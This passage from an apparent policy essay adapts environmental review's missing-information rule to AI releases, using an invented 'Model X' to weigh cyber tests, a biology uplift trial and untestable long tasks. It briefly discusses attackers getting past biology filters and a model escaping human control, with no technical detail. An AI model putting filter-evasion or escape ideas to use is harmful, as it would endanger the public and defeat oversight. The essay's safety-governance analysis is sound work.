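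Barnett and Thiergart concede that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. Their proposal is therefore a closure requirement and would stop some releases that the missing-information rule would allow. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) is closer to the environmental rule. It would make the required evidence depend on the harm's severity, its reversibility, and the available alternatives, and it accepts that people can sometimes justify acting without a complete explanation.

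### One release with three gaps

Suppose a company has spent $2 billion developing Model X. The company proposes to host the model for public use with ordinary safeguards and publish the weights on the same day. It could instead delay the release, limit access to vetted customers, add stronger safeguards, or host the model without publishing the weights. All figures for Model X are invented.

Model X failed all 20 runs of a simulated attack on a company's network, but the test was weak because the testers gave it only basic tools and little computing time. Engineers could build better tools and rerun the test in two weeks for $2 million, or 0.1% of the model's development cost. The new result is essential because a successful attack would be a good reason to restrict the model's cybersecurity features and keep the weights private. Neither the time nor the cost is exorbitant, so both the 1978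 and 1986 rules require the company to run the test before release.

If Model X then fails 100 runs with the better tools, the 95% upper bound on its success rate in the test falls from 14% to about 3%. Even better tools might give a different result, but the word "essential" lets the company stop testing when no plausible result would change its choice. It reaches that point later for published weights than for a hosted model, because attackers could keep improving their tools for years and the company could not respond by restricting the model.

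Nobody has measured how much Model X helps beginners with the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. A trial to measure this with about 700 people would take ten months and cost $20 million.

This information is essential to the decision about the weights because the company would have a strong reason never to publish them if the model doubled a novice's chance of success. The trial would cost 1% of the development budget, and the company could earn money from the hosted model while it waited. This cost is hard to call exorbitant, so the company must finish the trial before it publishes the weights.

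For the hosted release, the trial could still change the choice of safeguards, but the company could probably show that the trial's cost was exorbitant. Delay counts as a cost under the rule, and ten months might be most of the model's commercial life. The company could then release the model with a full analysis of the gap. Under the rule, it could even use only ordinary safeguards.

If the company adopted strong safeguards immediately, fewer trial results could change its decision, so it might argue that the missing information was no longer essential. It would first have to consider whether a very bad result, such as a fivefold increase in novices' success, would justify limiting access or withdrawing the model. It would also have to include delaying the release among the options it compared, unlike the agency in the Chukchi Sea case, which left out the option of selling no leases when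 it compared spills.

**Tasks longer than any test.** Model X completes most of the longest tasks in every available test suite, and these take an expert several weeks. The company wants to know whether the model could carry out a project that would take a team a year, such as a sustained attack on many hospitals. The model would be replaced before a year-long test finished, and nobody has a validated way to extrapolate from shorter tasks.

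Information about the system's dangerous capabilities is essential because it could affect every alternative. The company cannot yet measure those capabilities fully, so the duty allows it to release the system if it provides an analysis. This applies even to releasing the weights, which nobody could recall afterward. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a separate rule against irreversible releases.

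The two versions of the rule would produce different statements.

| Gap | Statement under the 1978 rule | Statement under the 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cyber test | The new result | The new result |
| Missing trial with novices (hosted release) | Why the company wants to release now, weighed against the possible harm; an epidemic that someone causes with the model's help, and how likely it is | That the trial is missing and why it matters; earlier trials and experts' disagreements; the company's evaluation of the danger |
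| Tasks longer than any test | The same weighing; a year-long attack on hospitals, and how likely it is | That no test exists and why it matters; scores on shorter tasks and the trend; the company's evaluation of the danger |

Once the company has the cyber result, it does not have to do a special analysis of that gap. The 1986 Federal Register notice cites a case in which the Ninth Circuit required no worst-case analysis because the agency had obtained the information it needed. If the new test shows a danger, the company must analyse the danger like any other known harm.

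The 1986 rule would require a forecast for the year-long tasks to use methods that scientists generally accept, and no such method exists for this extrapolation. However, the council expected ordinary professional practices, such as literature searches and peer review, to qualify in many cases. A forecast that outside experts had reviewed would therefore probably satisfy the rule, though it might still be wrong.

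### A sample entry

The entry below is for the missing trial and covers a hosted release with biological filters. It combines the four statements of the 1986 rule with the worst case and its probability, which the 1978 rule required.

> Nobody has measured how much Model X helps a novice with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. A suitable trial would need about 700 people, ten months and $20 million. If it showed that novices with Model X succeeded at least twice as often as novices with only the internet, the company would restrict the model's biology features to vetted laboratories. In a trial of mid-2025 models, 5.2% of novices with AI help completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, but the data were compatible with anything from a large decrease to a 2.6-fold increase. Model X scores higher than those models on virology questions. Two of six outside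 experts expect it to at least double a novice's success, and the company puts the chance of that at 10% to 50%. In the worst plausible case, someone gets past the filters, makes a virus that spreads between people, and releases it. The company estimates that 1 to 10 people a year will seriously try, that each has a 1% to 10% chance of getting past the filters, and that the model's help will then lead to an epidemic in 0.1% to 1% of cases. These estimates imply a probability of between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 per year for such an epidemic.

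NASA's current rule on missing information would require little more than the first sentence. The 1986 rule would let the company call the epidemic unlikely without giving its probability.

The range is useful even though it spans a factor of 1,000. Its upper end, a yearly chance of 1 in 100, would be very hard to defend, and readers can see from the calculation which estimates produce it. One of them is the chance of getting past the filters, which red-teamers could measure much better within weeks. If they showed that it was at most 1%, the upper end would fall to 1 in 1,000. This is another gap that is essential and affordable to close, so the company must close it before release.

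The company would explain its final choice in a separate record of decision. The Federal Register notice quotes a 1978 ruling that the costs a decision-maker must weigh include "the costs of proceeding without more and better information". For Model X, the company would have to explain why giving access now justifies proceeding without better information, and why limiting access to vetted customers would not achieve most of the benefit.

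### Design questions for a legislature

The developer should write the statement, because it has the model and the test records, but it should not have the final say on which missing information is essential or what a test would cost. A formal review can add very little, as NIH's review of the frost bacteria showed.

The regulator should therefore choose an independent reviewer, and developers should pay for the review through a common fund. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends independent assessment where consequences are severe, assumptions are contested, or an institution's incentives threaten a credible review. All of these conditions apply to Model X. As in environmental review, agencies with special expertise should also comment. Health authorities, for example, should comment on the missing trial.

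Unlike the 1986 rule, an AI law should take the severity of the harm into account when defining "exorbitant", because a delay that is excessive for a minor fraud risk may be reasonable for a biological weapons risk. Calculating the value of each test would account for severity in theory, but the developer could choose the probabilities to get the answer it wanted.

A fixed presumption would be easier to enforce for the most severe risks. For example, the law could presume that a test is not too burdensome if it costs at most 2% of the model's development budget and delays a hosted release by at most 60 days, or publication of the weights by at most a year. Model X's cyber test would meet both limits. The trial with novices would meet them for publication of the weights but not for the hosted release. The exact figures are a political choice. The limit on delay should apply to all the tests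 together, since developers can usually run them at the same time.

Delay should count as a cost only if the developer started testing as early as it reasonably could. Otherwise a company could make the cost of any trial exorbitant by waiting until the week before launch to start it. US pesticide law has a similar condition.

A percentage limit is also lenient toward small developers. If a model cost $20 million to develop, the limit would be $400,000, and the cost of the trial with novices would far exceed it even if the model were as dangerous as a more expensive one. A regulator could use industry fees to pay for one trial that covered several similar models.

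A duty that began only at release would miss harm during testing and internal use, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. In environmental review, an agency can first write a short assessment (the council suggested 10 to 15 pages) to decide whether it needs a full statement. An AI developer could likewise write a short assessment of containment, theft and untested capabilities before wide internal use. It could then write a full statement before any outside release.

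A statement written before training would have to be more limited, because the model cannot be tested yet. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind forecasts of a future model's abilities. They find no robust way to justify one of these, that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop before the dangerous ability develops. They think it may be feasible to track training inputs such as computing power, data and methods. A statement at this stage should therefore concentrate on those inputs and on security.

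Updates should trigger the duty if they could plausibly change the answer to a question in the statement. New weights would usually qualify, and so would new tools or much more computing power per answer. The duty would therefore cover a "Pro" version of an existing model, but not a correction to the user interface.

**What can the developer keep secret?** The developer should prepare a public version and a confidential one. Barnett and Thiergart would withhold from the public anything that could alert attackers to a new way of causing harm. The public version should still state each gap, the decision it affects and the range of probabilities. Laboratory protocols and working methods for getting past the filters belong in the confidential version. The reviewer should approve each omission and state publicly whether the confidential evidence supports the published summary, because a developer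 could otherwise use secrecy to hide a weak test.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) compares AI documents with environmental impact statements and argues that AI systems need documentation that changes with them. Requiring constant revision of everything would produce a lot of paperwork, so the law needs to specify when the developer must revise the statement.

The ranges in the statement can set the threshold for a supplement. The entry for Model X puts each attacker's chance of getting past the filters at 1% to 10%. If researchers later succeeded in 20% of realistic attempts, the company would have to publish a supplement and reconsider its decision. A 5% success rate would require neither, because it falls within the range. For a hosted model, the company could respond by strengthening the filters or restricting access. Once the weights were public, a supplement could warn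 people but could not undo the release.

Under NEPA, a court can stop an action until the agency has completed its analysis, but it cannot choose the outcome. The same limit makes sense for AI, because judges are better able to judge whether a developer skipped an affordable test than whether a risk is acceptable. A court should be able to order the missing test or analysis and pause only the part of the release that depends on it. In Model X's case, it could block publication of the weights until the developer completed the trial, while leaving the hosted model available.

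Such an order is useful only before the weights are public, so the developer should publish the statement at least 30 days before releasing them. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling lets courts leave an approval in place despite a defect in the statement, unless correcting it might have changed the decision. For irreversible releases, a legislature could instead require the developer to show that the missing analysis would not have changed the decision.

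### Objections and replies

Critics have good reason to expect boilerplate, given the record of environmental review. Aagaard writes that NEPA "generates too much rote discussion and not enough penetrating analysis". An AI company could produce rote discussion with even less effort by having a model write it.

The best protection is to require an entry only for gaps that could change the decision, and to make each entry name the result that would change it, which a standard paragraph cannot easily do. Someone responsible should also have to defend the entry in person. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker sign a statement of what they understand and show that they can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise the safety argument. They have not yet tried these tests of understanding in practice, so nobody knows how well this works.

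A determined company could still invent plausible numbers, and only a competent reviewer would notice. But a duty can have some effect even if people often satisfy it with rote text. Aagaard reports that most studies found NEPA had "a moderately positive effect" on how much agencies considered the environment.

Delay is a serious objection. Environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average, far longer than most AI models stay current, though that time covered much more than the search for missing information. The tests would delay Model X's hosted release by a few weeks if the company wrote the statement during testing. Defenders who needed the model to find software flaws could get limited access sooner.

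The larger danger is that the reviewer would be slow. The law should set a deadline and say what happens if the reviewer misses it. In that case, a hosted release with strong safeguards could go ahead, but publishing the weights would have to wait.

Opponents might also sue to stop models they dislike for other reasons, and in environmental law, lawsuits over large projects are common and slow. An AI law could limit such suits by leaving most enforcement to the regulator and letting outsiders sue only within 30 days and over a gap that the developer had left out or wrongly called inessential. Banning outside lawsuits would go too far, since a regulator may be timid or too close to the industry. In the Chukchi Sea case, a court corrected the arbitrary oil estimate only because opponents had sued.

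The objection about speculation helped to end worst-case analysis, and it is the hardest to answer because there is so much to speculate about with AI. One reply is to ask for a range of outcomes with probabilities instead of a single worst case. During the 1986 revision, a commenter suggested replacing the worst case with a "spectrum of events". The council did not adopt the phrase, but it accepted that the evidence would sometimes call for a range of impacts, according to the Federal Register notice.

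Requiring credible evidence also rules out fanciful scenarios, but it can exclude a real danger that is too new for anyone to have studied. The break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to the scenario of a long attack on hospitals. Evidence that a model could escape all human control is much weaker, and a developer could cite that to leave out the most severe outcome. The developer should at least have to name each catastrophe it excluded, explain why, and cite the best opposing view. This would add perhaps a page to the statement and let the reviewer challenge the exclusion before the release.
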